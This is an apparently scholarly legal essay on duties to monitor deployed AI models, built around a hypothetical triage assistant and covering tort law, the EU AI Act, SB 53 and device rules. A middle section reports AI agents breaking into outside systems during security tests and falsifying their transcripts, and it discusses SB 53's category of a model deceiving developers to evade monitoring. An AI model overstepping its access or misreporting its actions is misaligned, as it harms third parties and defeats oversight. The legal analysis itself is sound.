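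Profit is a weaker ground for a duty to monitor than it first appears, because some developers give their models away. Basing the duty on involvement, so that a lab that runs, updates and scans its model owes more than one that only released it, would penalize careful labs. Suppose two labs have identical models. One reads its complaints and sends out corrections every month, and the other stops accepting complaints. If involvement creates the duty, patients can sue only the first lab, whose lawyers will then advise it to stop accepting complaints too.

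One solution is to base the duty on what a developer could do at reasonable cost, whether or not it has ever done it. Both labs could read complaints, so both would have to read them. Courts have not fully adopted this, and some have counted a company's earlier efforts to warn people as a reason to impose a duty on it.

The hospital group is closer to the harm than the lab and can detect missed emergencies far better, so the claim that nobody else can monitor as well as the lab is false as it stands. But the group can't tell whether the model caused a rise in misses, or whether other hospitals have the same problem. Its duty also doesn't cancel the lab's, just as a tyre maker that hears of blowouts must act on them even though drivers must check their tyres.

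The argument therefore supports a narrower duty than its premises suggest. A developer should announce changes, compare versions before releasing them, scan its own records for faults, and investigate reports, but it doesn't have to count missed emergencies.

### American law on warnings after a sale

The nearest American rule is the post-sale duty to warn. The American Law Institute, an association of judges, professors and practising lawyers, publishes Restatements, which summarise the law of the states and which courts can choose to adopt. Section 10 of its Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability (1998) makes a seller liable for harm that results from its failure to warn after a sale, if a reasonable person in its position would have given a warning. A reasonable person would do so if:

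1. the seller is aware, or ought to be, of a substantial danger from its product;
2. the seller can identify the people to warn, and can assume that they don't know of the risk;
3. a warning can reach those people, and they can act on it; and
4. the risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning.

The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *John A. Lewis vs. Ariens Company* (2001) shows how these conditions limit the duty. In 1988, Lewis lost four fingers to a snow blower that Ariens had sold in 1966 and he had bought second-hand in 1982. Studies from 1971 and 1975 had described such accidents and recommended warnings. The court adopted section 10 but decided that Ariens owed Lewis no warning, because he belonged to a "universe too diffuse and too large" for a manufacturer to identify.

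The drafters worried about the burden on sellers. *Analyzing Manufacturers' Duties with Respect to Post-Sale Safety Improvements* (Ross, 2003) reports that James Henderson and Aaron Twerski, two law professors who led the work, called post-sale warnings a "monster duty". But the usual justification for the duty resembles the argument about AI developers. *Recovering Under the Theory of Failure to Issue Post-Sale Warnings* (Law Journal Newsletters, 2004) bases the duty on the manufacturer's "unique and superior position" to follow how consumers use and adapt its products.

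The lab in the triage case would easily meet three of the four conditions. It bills the software firm, so it knows whom to warn. Under the Restatement's comments, the people warned need only be able to reduce the risk, so the lab would not have to find the callers. The firm could return to the older version or alert the hospital. Sending an email is a tiny burden compared with 36 serious injuries. The parties would dispute whether the lab, which didn't know of the fault, should have known.

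The Restatement's official comment favours the lab on that point. It describes constant monitoring of products in the field as usually too burdensome to support a duty to warn. Most post-sale duties arise because somebody brings new information to the seller. But if the seller has reasonable grounds to suspect a hidden risk, especially a grave one, it may have to investigate. The comment treats prescription drugs and medical devices differently, because courts have traditionally expected their makers to keep testing and monitoring after sale.

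The burden is much lighter for a developer that runs the model on its own computers. Ariens would have had to find its snow blowers in thousands of garages, but every use of the lab's model passes through the lab. Searching the transcripts overnight for drug doses would hardly be too burdensome. Searching transcripts would not reveal a missed stroke, though, so the lab would depend on its customers to report those, as Ariens did. The developer of an open-weight model is in a worse position than Ariens, because it usually can't identify the people who run its model.

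There are also good reasons to treat a model like a drug. A drug trial may enrol a few thousand people, so a side effect that strikes one patient in 10,000 will often appear only after approval. Patients can't see the danger, and the maker can't predict every effect from the chemistry. Language models raise similar problems. Drug makers, however, receive reports from doctors through a system of medical regulation. Medmarc's *Post-Sale Duties* notes that the US Food and Drug Administration also requires surveillance of medical devices after sale, in addition to what courts require. Labs have no comparable stream of reports about errors such as missed strokes. On the other hand, a drug's formula normally stays the same after approval, while a lab may change its model several times a year, which gives it more reason to check again for harm.

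Courts in Minnesota have gone further than the comment, but only in special cases. *Hodder v. Goodyear* (1988) concerned the K-rim, a multi-piece wheel rim that could explode when a mechanic changed the tyre, and had done so about 134 times in millions of tyre changes. Goodyear had stopped making the rim by 1969, but it kept selling tyres for it, advertised it as late as 1977 and had begun to warn people. Because of these facts together, the state's supreme court found a continuing duty to warn. In *Kociemba v. Searle* (1989), a case about a contraceptive device, a federal court in Minnesota added a continuing duty to test, which applies only if the maker knows of a problem, still sells or advertises the product and already has a duty to warn.

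The K-rim case supports the premise about profit, because the court counted Goodyear's continuing business against it. But the court also counted the warnings Goodyear had chosen to give. In a 1995 case about asbestos fireproofing, a federal appeals court relied on pamphlets and letters in which the maker, W.R. Grace, had told building owners how to manage the risk. Both cases show that the worry about a duty based on involvement punishing careful companies is not just theoretical.

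States disagree about what a maker owes after a sale. New Jersey law covers dangers that a maker "reasonably should discover" after the product leaves its control, according to Riker Danzig's *After The Sale*. A federal appeals court concluded in 1998 that Nebraska would not recognise any post-sale duty. Michigan requires warnings about hidden defects, but its supreme court refused in 1995 to require a maker to repair or recall its machines, partly because it thought agencies were better able to weigh the cost of finding and refitting them. That reason hardly applies to an AI lab that can restore an earlier version of its model within an hour.

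It is also unclear when the sale of a model ends. The lab sells access every day, so a patient could argue that each call to the model is a new sale, and that a seller's ordinary duties apply to a version the lab knows to be faulty. Choi doubts whether AI counts as a product when teams of people continually manage and service it. Either way, the lab would struggle to present itself as a manufacturer whose goods left the factory long ago.

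The family would face another obstacle if it sued the lab only for failing to monitor the model. Bexis (2010), who writes for lawyers defending drug and device makers, collects rulings in which American courts refused to treat failure to test as a separate claim. In a 1989 cigarette case, for instance, a federal appeals court called it a variation of failure to warn. By the same logic, the family would have to show that monitoring would have led the lab to issue a warning or change the model.

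### Closeness and carelessness

In *Proximity-Driven Liability* (2014), the law professor Bryant Walker Smith argued that companies are gaining information about, access to, and control over their products and users, and that this could expand what they owe to the people their products endanger. His main example was the connected car. Carmakers once lost track of a car after it was sold, but they can now collect its driving data and update its software remotely.

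Each kind of closeness weakens a limit described in section 10. A company with more information should know of more risks, and one with access to its users can warn them easily. A company that controls the system can also remove the danger itself. On this reasoning, a lab that runs its model on its own computers would owe far more than one that publishes the weights.

If liability grows the way Smith describes, companies have a reason to keep their distance from the models they release. A developer could escape most of the duty to monitor by releasing a model that it can neither observe nor repair, which may be the more dangerous choice. Courts could respond by asking whether it was careful to release the model that way. Choi similarly suggests that the developer of an unpredictable model probably remains responsible for releasing "a volatile system without proper controls", even if it could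 not foresee the specific harm.

Choi would use negligence law to examine the conduct of the people who design, test, deploy and maintain AI systems. He objects that product liability treats a product as separate from its makers. That may make sense if the product is final on release, but he fears it encourages AI companies to release their systems and then disclaim responsibility for what happens next. Because he includes maintenance, a lab that failed to check on its model after release could be careless in the same way as one that skipped a test beforehand.

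American courts rarely dispute that a defendant in a negligence case owes a duty of care, because they tend to recognise a general obligation not to create unreasonable risks to others. Choi expects some difficult exceptions. A court might find that the developer of a free service owes no duty to a distant victim whom it could not have foreseen. A developer also has a stronger defence if somebody else has substantially changed its model's behaviour by retraining it.

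The harder issue is how much care the law should demand. Under the usual standard of reasonable care, following industry practice is no defence if the whole industry is too lax. Doctors and lawyers face a different standard, customary care, which excuses them if they follow an established practice in their field, even if only a minority use it. Choi thinks customary care arguably suits AI better, because methods are changing quickly and experts disagree about them.

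Customary care seems a poor fit for monitoring, however. Sidhu and colleagues found that several large AI companies publish little detail about how they monitor their models' outputs. A lab could bring an expert to testify that developers don't normally check for wrong medical answers, and the family might lose for that reason. A court could instead follow the 1932 *T.J. Hooper* case, in which two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather reports. Few tugboat owners supplied radios then, but Judge Learned Hand still held the owners responsible, reasoning that a whole trade may lag behind in adopting a useful device.

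Choi replies to this kind of worry that customary care would at least force experts to describe their industry's practices in court, and that judges could still punish obviously unacceptable ones. He wants someone to compile a list of the worst practices in AI development. Changing the model behind a hospital's phone line without telling anyone would be a good candidate.

### The German duty to observe a product

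German law imposes a much more general duty on makers to watch their products. In 1981, the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, decided two cases about fungicides that apple growers said had stopped working because the fungus had become resistant. In one of them, it held that a maker must continually follow scientific and technical progress in its field and inform users about harmful effects. Since at least then, German lawyers have generally recognised product observation as a duty in its own right, according to Schwenzer's article on makers' duties to recall and warn, *Rückruf- und Warnpflichten des Warenherstellers*.

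The duty is part of fault liability. Its passive side is collecting and evaluating complaints, and its active side includes looking for accident reports and new research. A maker can still argue that a particular kind of monitoring would cost too much, but unlike an American seller, it can't start by assuming that monitoring is usually too burdensome.

The fungicide cases also resemble the triage case in that the harm comes from people's reliance on the product. The growers lost fruit because they relied on a fungicide that no longer worked and so didn't use another, not because the fungicide damaged the apples. The court accepted that a maker can be liable for such losses. Similarly, when the triage assistant tells a patient that she can wait until tomorrow, she doesn't go to hospital that night.

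The court extended the duty in 1986, after a rider died in a crash on a Honda motorcycle that someone had fitted with another company's handlebar fairing, a shell that deflects wind. It held that a maker's duty of observation can include dangers that arise from combining its product with other firms' accessories. It also applied the duty to Honda's German sales company, which matters for foreign AI labs that sell through a local subsidiary. The case is well known enough that Körber and Effer-Uhe (2006) modelled an exam problem for trainee lawyers on it.

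Under the court's ruling, the duty is strongest for accessories that the product needs, or for which the maker has provided fittings such as drilled holes. For other accessories in common use, the duty applies only if the maker has a concrete reason to suspect danger. An AI lab's programming interface closely resembles a drilled hole, because the lab provides it so that other firms can attach their products to the model. On that analogy, the lab would have to pay attention to how the model behaves inside products such as the triage assistant, even though the software firm made the rest.

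The analogy has limits. A motorcycle has a modest number of popular accessories, and Honda could test a fairing on its own machine. A lab with 10,000 business customers can't test every product, and it may never see the outdated guideline that caused an error in one of them. A German court might therefore expect the lab to investigate patterns in complaints and to examine the most common kinds of product, but not to know each one.

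In American law, the Restatement treats drugs as an exception to the rule that sellers needn't monitor their products. In Germany, Klinger's thesis on accessories from other makers, *Die Produktbeobachtungspflicht bezüglich Fremdzubehörteilen* (1998), considers whether the statutory rules on medicines and medical devices express a principle that courts could apply more widely. Drug makers must tell patients about interactions with other medicines. Similarly, a fairing can make a motorcycle unstable, and a model update can conflict with a software firm's standing instructions.

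### English law and the statement of July 2026

English law has no general duty like the German one, so whether a lab must monitor its model depends on whether it owes the injured person a duty of care. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce addressed that question in its legal statement of 7 July 2026, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, which Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted.

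The taskforce expects contracts to allocate most of the losses between companies. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) gives the example of a model developer that excludes liability for a customer's particular use and makes the customer responsible for testing. These terms can decide which company bears the cost, but they don't bind a patient who never agreed to them. A patient with no contract would normally claim in negligence.

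The maker of a specialised product is fairly likely to owe a duty of care. The taskforce's example is software that helps radiologists read scans. Its developer may owe patients a duty if it knew, or should have known, that the software was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would find hard to detect. The taskforce supports this with *Hollis v Dow Corning* (1995), a Canadian case about a breast implant. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) describes the case as an example of liability split between a doctor and a supplier. The software firm in the triage case seems more exposed to liability than the developer in the taskforce's example, because a radiologist at least looks at the scan, while no nurse listens to the calls that the assistant rates as not urgent.

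The lab has a better chance of avoiding a duty, since the taskforce largely does not hold developers of general-purpose models responsible for unforeseeable or badly tested uses. But developers may owe a duty if a foreseeable use causes foreseeable harm. Mandagere connects this point with *Raine v OpenAI*, a pending Californian case in which a family alleges that ChatGPT contributed to their son's suicide and argues that OpenAI should have had better safeguards for vulnerable users. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT referred him to crisis resources more than a hundred times. A company that offers a chatbot to the public would find it difficult to argue that it could not foresee conversations with people in distress.

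Phone triage is a less obvious use, but the lab would struggle to call it unforeseeable if it had advertised its model to hospitals or helped the software firm set up the product. A lab that studies how businesses use its model will often foresee more harms than one that doesn't, so English law may also penalise the more attentive developer. The penalty should be small, because courts ask what a reasonable developer would have foreseen, not only what this one foresaw.

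The taskforce thinks that an application developer, or anyone else in the supply chain, is more likely to have assumed a duty of care if it has actively sent out updates to address risks of harm. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* traces the idea to *Tulip Trading v Bitcoin Association* (2023), in which the owner of allegedly stolen cryptocurrency sued the developers of the underlying software. The Court of Appeal found it arguable that the developers owed duties to owners because they took active steps to correct errors in the code, but it didn't decide whether they owed those duties.

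A&O Shearman acknowledges that the taskforce's position could discourage helpful updates but thinks other risks will probably outweigh this. If a court finds that a developer owed a duty anyway, holding back a correction may breach it, and more people will be injured and inclined to sue. This argument works well for the software firm, which probably owes patients a duty whatever it does, but less well for the lab, which might owe them none until it starts issuing safety corrections. Labs would lose customers if they stopped improving their models, so they will probably keep issuing updates. But they may become reluctant to describe an update as a safety correction, which would give the software firm less reason to test it at once.

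Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) reports the taskforce's view that developers or deployers are very likely to be liable for an AI's foreseeable autonomous acts, depending partly on how much supervision somebody exercised or should have exercised. Developers are much less likely to be liable when a criminal misuses their model, but they could be if the model was obviously dangerous and lacked suitable safeguards, or if they should have prevented the misuse and didn't. The taskforce compares them to knife makers, who aren't liable for stabbings. A&O Shearman doubts the comparison because misuse of a model can do far more widespread damage. A lab that scans its customers' conversations can also sometimes notice that one of them is planning a stabbing, which a knife maker has no way to do.

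Few AI cases have reached the English courts to test these views. A lab in the triage case could reasonably argue that it owed the callers no duty, and the patients could reasonably argue that it did if it had known about the hospital. The software firm and the hospital group have much less room to argue, so most of the legal pressure to monitor the model falls on the two parties that couldn't repair it.

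The taskforce recognised in its draft that professionals who use AI may find it difficult to monitor, because its outputs can be hard to predict or to explain afterwards. It suggested that in some cases courts would accept a limit to the checking a professional can reasonably do. In others, according to HSF Kramer, they would conclude that the professional should not have used AI at all. If the hospital group couldn't spare 10 nurse-hours a day, and neither the software firm nor the lab would help, the careful course might have been to keep its human receptionists.

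## Monitoring and logging duties in statutes

A statute can establish in advance whether an AI system must be monitored and by whom, rather than leaving a court to decide after someone sues. The EU's AI Act does this for systems it classes as high-risk, and California and New York have passed narrower laws for developers of the largest models. Medical device law has required monitoring after sale for much longer.

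### How the AI Act splits the work

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes in the text. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, and one entry covers "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" and systems that classify emergency calls. The software firm's assistant answers an ordinary hospital switchboard, but it probably falls under this entry because the hospital bought it to find the callers who cannot wait.

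| Article | Duty | Who holds it in the triage case |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Build the system so that it records events automatically | Software firm |
| 19 | Keep the logs under its control | Software firm |
| 26 | Monitor the system in use, keep the logs under its control, report problems | Hospital group |
| 72 | Collect and analyse data on performance after sale | Software firm |
| 73 | Report serious incidents to the authorities | Software firm, or the hospital group if it cannot reach the firm |
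| 55 | Track and report serious incidents involving the model | Lab, if its model is among the most capable |

Article 12 requires logs that help people spot situations in which the system presents a risk or undergoes a substantial modification, and that support monitoring by both the provider and the deployer. The Act lists specific fields, such as the time of each use and the names of the staff who checked the match, only for systems that identify people remotely by their bodies or faces. The software firm therefore decides what to log about a triage call.

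The minimum retention period for logs is six months, but Article 18 requires the firm to keep its technical documentation, including its monitoring plan, for ten years. Five years after the update, an investigator might be able to read what the firm had planned to check but have no record of what the assistant told anybody.

Article 26 requires the hospital group to monitor the assistant "on the basis of the instructions for use", which the software firm writes. The instructions must state how accurate the assistant is and by what measure, what maintenance it needs, and how to collect and interpret its logs. If they prescribe an audit of 200 calls a day, the hospital group must take measures to carry it out. If they recommend only a regular review of performance, a manager's glance at a chart once a month arguably satisfies the duty. The firm wants the hospital group to do as much of the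 checking as possible, but it may lose the contract to a competitor whose instructions require less.

If the hospital has reason to think that using the assistant as instructed may endanger people's health, it must also tell the firm and the national authority without undue delay and stop using the system. It would therefore have to put human receptionists back on the phones on day 60, when the doctor notices the missed calls.

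Article 72 requires more of the firm, which must "actively and systematically" collect, document and analyse data on the assistant's performance for as long as the product is in use. Waiting for complaints would not be enough, so the duty is closer to the German duty to observe a product than to the American duty to warn. A daily chart of urgent ratings would be an obvious part of the firm's monitoring. However, the article sets no frequency or sample size, and requires only that the monitoring be proportionate to the technology and its risks.

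The firm sets the details in its own plan. The Commission originally had to impose a binding template, but the amendment replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, which reproduces the legislators' reasons, explains that the change lets providers tailor monitoring to their organisations.

The firm needs the hospital to tell it which callers were ill, but neither Article 72 nor Article 26 clearly obliges the hospital to match its patients' records to the firm's calls. Article 72 mentions data that deployers "may" provide, and Article 26 requires the hospital to inform the firm "where relevant". The parties would therefore have to agree on this matching in their contract.

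### Fifteen days from when

Under Article 73, the firm must report a serious incident, which includes a death or serious harm to someone's health, as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident or probably did. There is also an outer limit:

| Type of incident | Latest report after the provider or deployer becomes aware |
|---|---|
| Serious harm to health | 15 days |
| Death | 10 days |
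| Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |

If the doctor alerts the firm on day 60, the firm must report by day 75, or by day 70 if one of the 48 seriously injured patients has died. An engineer may need longer than that to re-run the calls and find the cause, but the firm can file an incomplete report and finish it later.

The deadline in Article 73 starts only when somebody becomes aware of the incident. In the triage case, nobody connects the injuries with the assistant for the first 59 days of the fault, so on the natural reading no deadline is running, although a patient is seriously injured on most of those days. Article 73 therefore does little good without the monitoring that Article 72 requires.

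Once it has reported, the firm must investigate and correct the fault. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not investigate in a way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The safest course is to send callers to the receptionists and leave the faulty setup untouched. But this rule binds the system's provider, not the lab, which has the only copy of the faulty model. Article 73 would not prevent the lab from deleting it.

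When a firm builds a high-risk system on a lab's model, Article 25 of the EU AI Act requires the two to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the firm needs to comply with the Act. The agreement could include advance notice of updates and a promise to keep old versions, though the article mentions neither. The firm has a strong interest in asking for these terms because, as Punzi and colleagues explain, it keeps final responsibility for the system. If the national authority cannot get the information it needs about the model, it can ask the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, to obtain it.

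Article 25 also creates a less obvious risk for the lab, because a third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider in place of the original one. A substantial modification is a change that the provider's initial assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance. The firm could argue that the lab made such a change when it replaced the model, which quadrupled the missed calls. The lab would reply that it changed its own product, and that the firm had chosen to use whichever version was newest. If the firm won, the duty to monitor the assistant would pass to a company that has never dealt with the hospital, which is a good reason to doubt that a court would accept the argument.

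### Monitoring before logging, on paper

The amendment postponed the duties in Articles 12, 19 and 26 from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. The recitals give delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities as the reason. The triage assistant may well fall into both groups, since software that assesses patients can be a medical device. If it does, the earlier date would apply on a plain reading, though the firm's lawyers would presumably argue for the later one.

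Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter, which the amendment did not postpone. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms that the general starting date of 2 August 2026 still applies to every provision without its own date. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* accordingly lists both articles as applicable since that day to providers of high-risk AI in products such as medical devices. If that is right, a company must monitor such a system for two years before the system has to be able to log anything.

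In practice, the two articles bind almost nobody yet. Article 6, which defines high-risk systems, is among the postponed provisions, so it is hard to identify the providers who owe the duty. Article 72 monitoring is also meant to show whether a system still meets requirements that do not yet apply. The grace period in Article 111 limits the duties even more. It exempts high-risk systems that reach the market before the new dates, including every one now on sale, unless their design changes significantly after those dates.

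Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that one lawful sale before the deadline exempts all later sales of the same type and model, as long as the design stays the same. The software firm could sell its assistant to one hospital in November 2027 and to fifty more over the following years without having to log or monitor any of these systems under the Act. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, so the exemption would end then if the firm sold to public hospitals.

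The recitals do not define "significant change in design", so it is unclear whether a new model from the lab counts as one. If it does, a firm whose lab updates the model several times a year would lose its exemption within months, even though the lab made the change. Otherwise, the firm could replace the part that makes every decision and remain exempt. Firms will prefer the second reading, but it would defeat the purpose of the condition, because a model update caused the failure in the triage case.

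### Incidents involving the most capable models

The lab has its own duties if its model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Article 55 requires the developers of such models to evaluate them, to assess and reduce the risks, and to keep the models secure. They must also track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. These duties have applied since August 2025, although developers of models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026.

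The Act doesn't define "undue delay". A voluntary code of practice for these developers, published in July 2025, suggests limits from two days for disrupted infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health. According to HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026), an organisation that loses personal data must normally notify its regulator within 72 hours, and EU cybersecurity law requires some organisations to send an early warning within 24 hours. If a lab's AI agent breaks into a company, the company may therefore have less time to report than the lab.

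In the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. The companies disclosed the break-ins publicly, but it is unclear whether they had to report them. Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development that takes place before a model reaches the market or enters service, except for testing "in real world conditions".

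Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the case probably falls outside the reporting rules, because Article 55 applies to models on the market and this was an internal test of an unreleased model. He sees a structural gap, since developers carry out the most demanding tests before release. Aviation solved a similar problem by having independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as scheduled ones.

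The Commission is not sure that the exemption applies. It told MLex (2026) that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would decide case by case. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this "is not enough for legal certainty". Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, thinks the exemption stops applying once an agent leaves its test environment and starts operating in the real world.

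Uuk's reading fits the exemption's purpose better than its wording. The Act defines real-world testing as something a company does to gather data about a system outside a laboratory or simulation, and neither company had planned to do that. Küsters' argument is also weak on one point, because the exemption covers only testing before a model reaches the market. HSF Kramer notes that OpenAI named two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and "a more capable pre-release model", which suggests that the first was already on the market, so the exemption would be hard to apply to it. The harm must also be serious enough to meet the Act's definition of an incident, and in July HSF Kramer considered that question unsettled because the facts were still emerging.

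### The Commission's inquiries

By early September, the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies, its first formal step under the rules for general-purpose models. The Next Web reported that the AI Office's enforcement unit had only 36 people when its powers began. OpenAI and Anthropic had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests (Euronews, summarised in Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). In a speech on 14 October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

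KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Commission wants to know how many break-ins occurred, whether any affected European organisations, and how the companies have since changed their risk assessments. It also reports that the replies arrived on 24 November. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Bloomberg's unnamed sources suggested that the Commission could get around the exemption by treating the break-ins as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

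That theory may be the Commission's best one, because Article 55 requires the developer of a released model to assess the risks of developing such models as well as selling them. A developer with one model on the market would then have some duty to take care when testing the next. But the exemption's wording is still an obstacle, because it excludes testing before release from the whole Act.

As of 6 December, the Commission had opened no proceedings. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission's spokesperson said it was still assessing the replies. If the Commission finds a negligent or intentional breach, it can fine a company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Barry Scannell, an Irish technology lawyer, told MLex that fines are the limit of the AI Office's real power.

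### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The Act recognises four kinds of incident:

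1. Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to the model's weights, and a person is hurt or killed.
2. A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of the model, and a person is hurt or killed.
4. The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to provoke such deception does not count.

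A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. The triage fault causes 48 serious injuries, but it would not qualify even if it caused more than 50, because missing urgent calls is not one of those kinds of incident.

The summer's break-ins are a closer case. They injured nobody, so only the fourth category could apply. The OpenAI agents that falsified their transcripts seem to have deceived their developer, and the test was designed to provoke hacking but arguably not deception. OpenAI could still dispute that falsifying transcripts on a small scale showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

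Under SB 53, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it. Normally every three months, they must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The law therefore covers some activity that the EU's research exemption may leave out. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from these larger developers. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the EU's maximum fine would be at least €15 million, and it rises with revenue.

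New York's RAISE Act will apply from 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that brought it close to the Californian law. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred, a shorter deadline than California's. The state can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and a new office in its Department of Financial Services will oversee developers.

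The federal government has tried to stop such laws. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told advisers to draft a federal law that would override many of them. An executive order cannot override a state statute by itself. That takes a court ruling or an act of Congress, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposed moratorium on state AI laws.

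Neither state law requires a developer to look for errors such as missed strokes. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, but a developer could comply without ever checking an ordinary medical answer.

### The older model: medical devices

If the triage assistant is a medical device, the software firm already has to monitor it. The EU's Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017 and applied since 2021, requires manufacturers to gather and analyse data on a device's quality, performance and safety throughout its life. Article 72 of the AI Act uses similar language, and the Act's deadlines of 15, 10 and 2 days for reporting incidents resemble those in the Medical Device Regulation. For medical devices, the AI Act requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights and leaves reports of deaths and injuries to the medical rules.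 It lets the firm combine the two monitoring plans.

Unlike the AI Act, the device rules require a manufacturer to report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of certain incidents, even if each one is too minor or too expected to report by itself. The manufacturer must measure the increase against the rate it stated beforehand in the product's documentation, and its monitoring plan must explain how it will detect one. For the triage firm, that would mean writing down that 10 missed calls a day are normal and choosing a test that could distinguish 10 from 40. Forty a day could trigger a report under the device rules even if none of them harmed anyone and so none was reportable under Article 73 of the AI Act.

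In the United States, medical device manufacturers must generally tell the Food and Drug Administration within 30 days of learning that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that would be likely to cause one if it happened again. They have five working days if the danger calls for urgent action to protect the public. Hospitals have ten working days to report device-related deaths to the agency and the manufacturer, and must normally report serious injuries to the manufacturer. A manufacturer counts as aware once any of its employees is, even if that employee never told a manager.

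Active monitoring is less common than reporting because the agency orders formal surveillance studies only for particular devices. This may help explain the shortage of surveillance plans that Dolin and colleagues describe.

### Systems outside these statutes

A chatbot that advises tenants whether they can fight an eviction could cause a tenant to lose her home. It is not a medical device, and the AI Act's high-risk category for justice covers tools for courts and similar bodies, not for the people who appear before them. The Act would require the chatbot's maker to tell users that they are talking to a machine, but not to keep logs, check answers or report mistakes. The same applies to most general assistants, whatever people ask them.

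A provider can also exempt some systems on the high-risk list by deciding that they pose no significant risk, for example because they only prepare for a human assessment. The provider must document this judgement and register the system, but does not need prior approval. The triage firm could describe its ratings as preparation for a nurse's decision. That argument would fail for the most important group, callers the assistant rates as not urgent, because no nurse hears their calls.

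Developers of general-purpose models below the systemic-risk threshold must document their models and inform the companies that build on them, but the duty to track incidents in Article 55 of the AI Act does not cover them. The Act also excludes military systems. In the United States, SB 53 and the RAISE Act exclude developers whose models are smaller than the threshold and companies that only build products on a large model. Other laws cover particular uses, such as a California law that requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts.

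If a volunteer uses a downloaded open-weight model to run a free advice line for tenants in her town, none of the statutes above requires anyone to read any of the conversations.

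## Failing to look and failing to act

In the triage case, nobody checks the assistant's ratings for 60 days. Suppose instead that an engineer at the software firm had charted them, noticed in the first week that urgent ratings had fallen by a third, and done nothing about it. The same patients would have had untreated strokes, but they could more easily show that the firm was careless. They would have to show only that a careful firm would have acted on the drop, not that it would have checked the ratings.

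### The price of looking

The Learned Hand formula comes from a case about a missing watchman. In January 1944, the barge *Anna C* broke away from a New York pier, drifted into a tanker and sank. The man employed to stay aboard had been ashore for 21 hours. If he had been aboard, he could have called nearby tugs, which had pumps. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the man's absence made the barge's owner partly at fault. Hand reasoned that care requires a precaution when its burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the loss, L. The harbour was crowded with wartime traffic, so he thought it fair to expect a man aboard during daylight working hours.

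The same test applies to the nurses' audit of 200 calls a day. The fault causes 30 extra misses a day, and one in 50 ends in serious injury, so it adds 0.6 serious injuries a day. Suppose the audit flags a problem within two days, and staff need three more to confirm the fault and return to the old model. The fault then causes 3 extra serious injuries instead of 36.

| Term | Calculation | Result |
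|---|---|---|
| B, the cost of auditing | 10 nurse-hours × €40 × 60 days | €24,000 |
| L, the loss the audit would avert | 33 injuries × €100,000 | €3.3 million |
| P at which the two sides are equal | €24,000 ÷ €3.3 million | about 0.7% |

So the audit is worth its cost if the chance of such a fault in those 60 days is higher than about 0.7%. If the lab replaces its model once in that time, that means about one update in 140 would have to introduce such a fault. The figure of €100,000 is low for a stroke patient who needs lifelong care. At €1 million per injury, the threshold falls to 0.07%.

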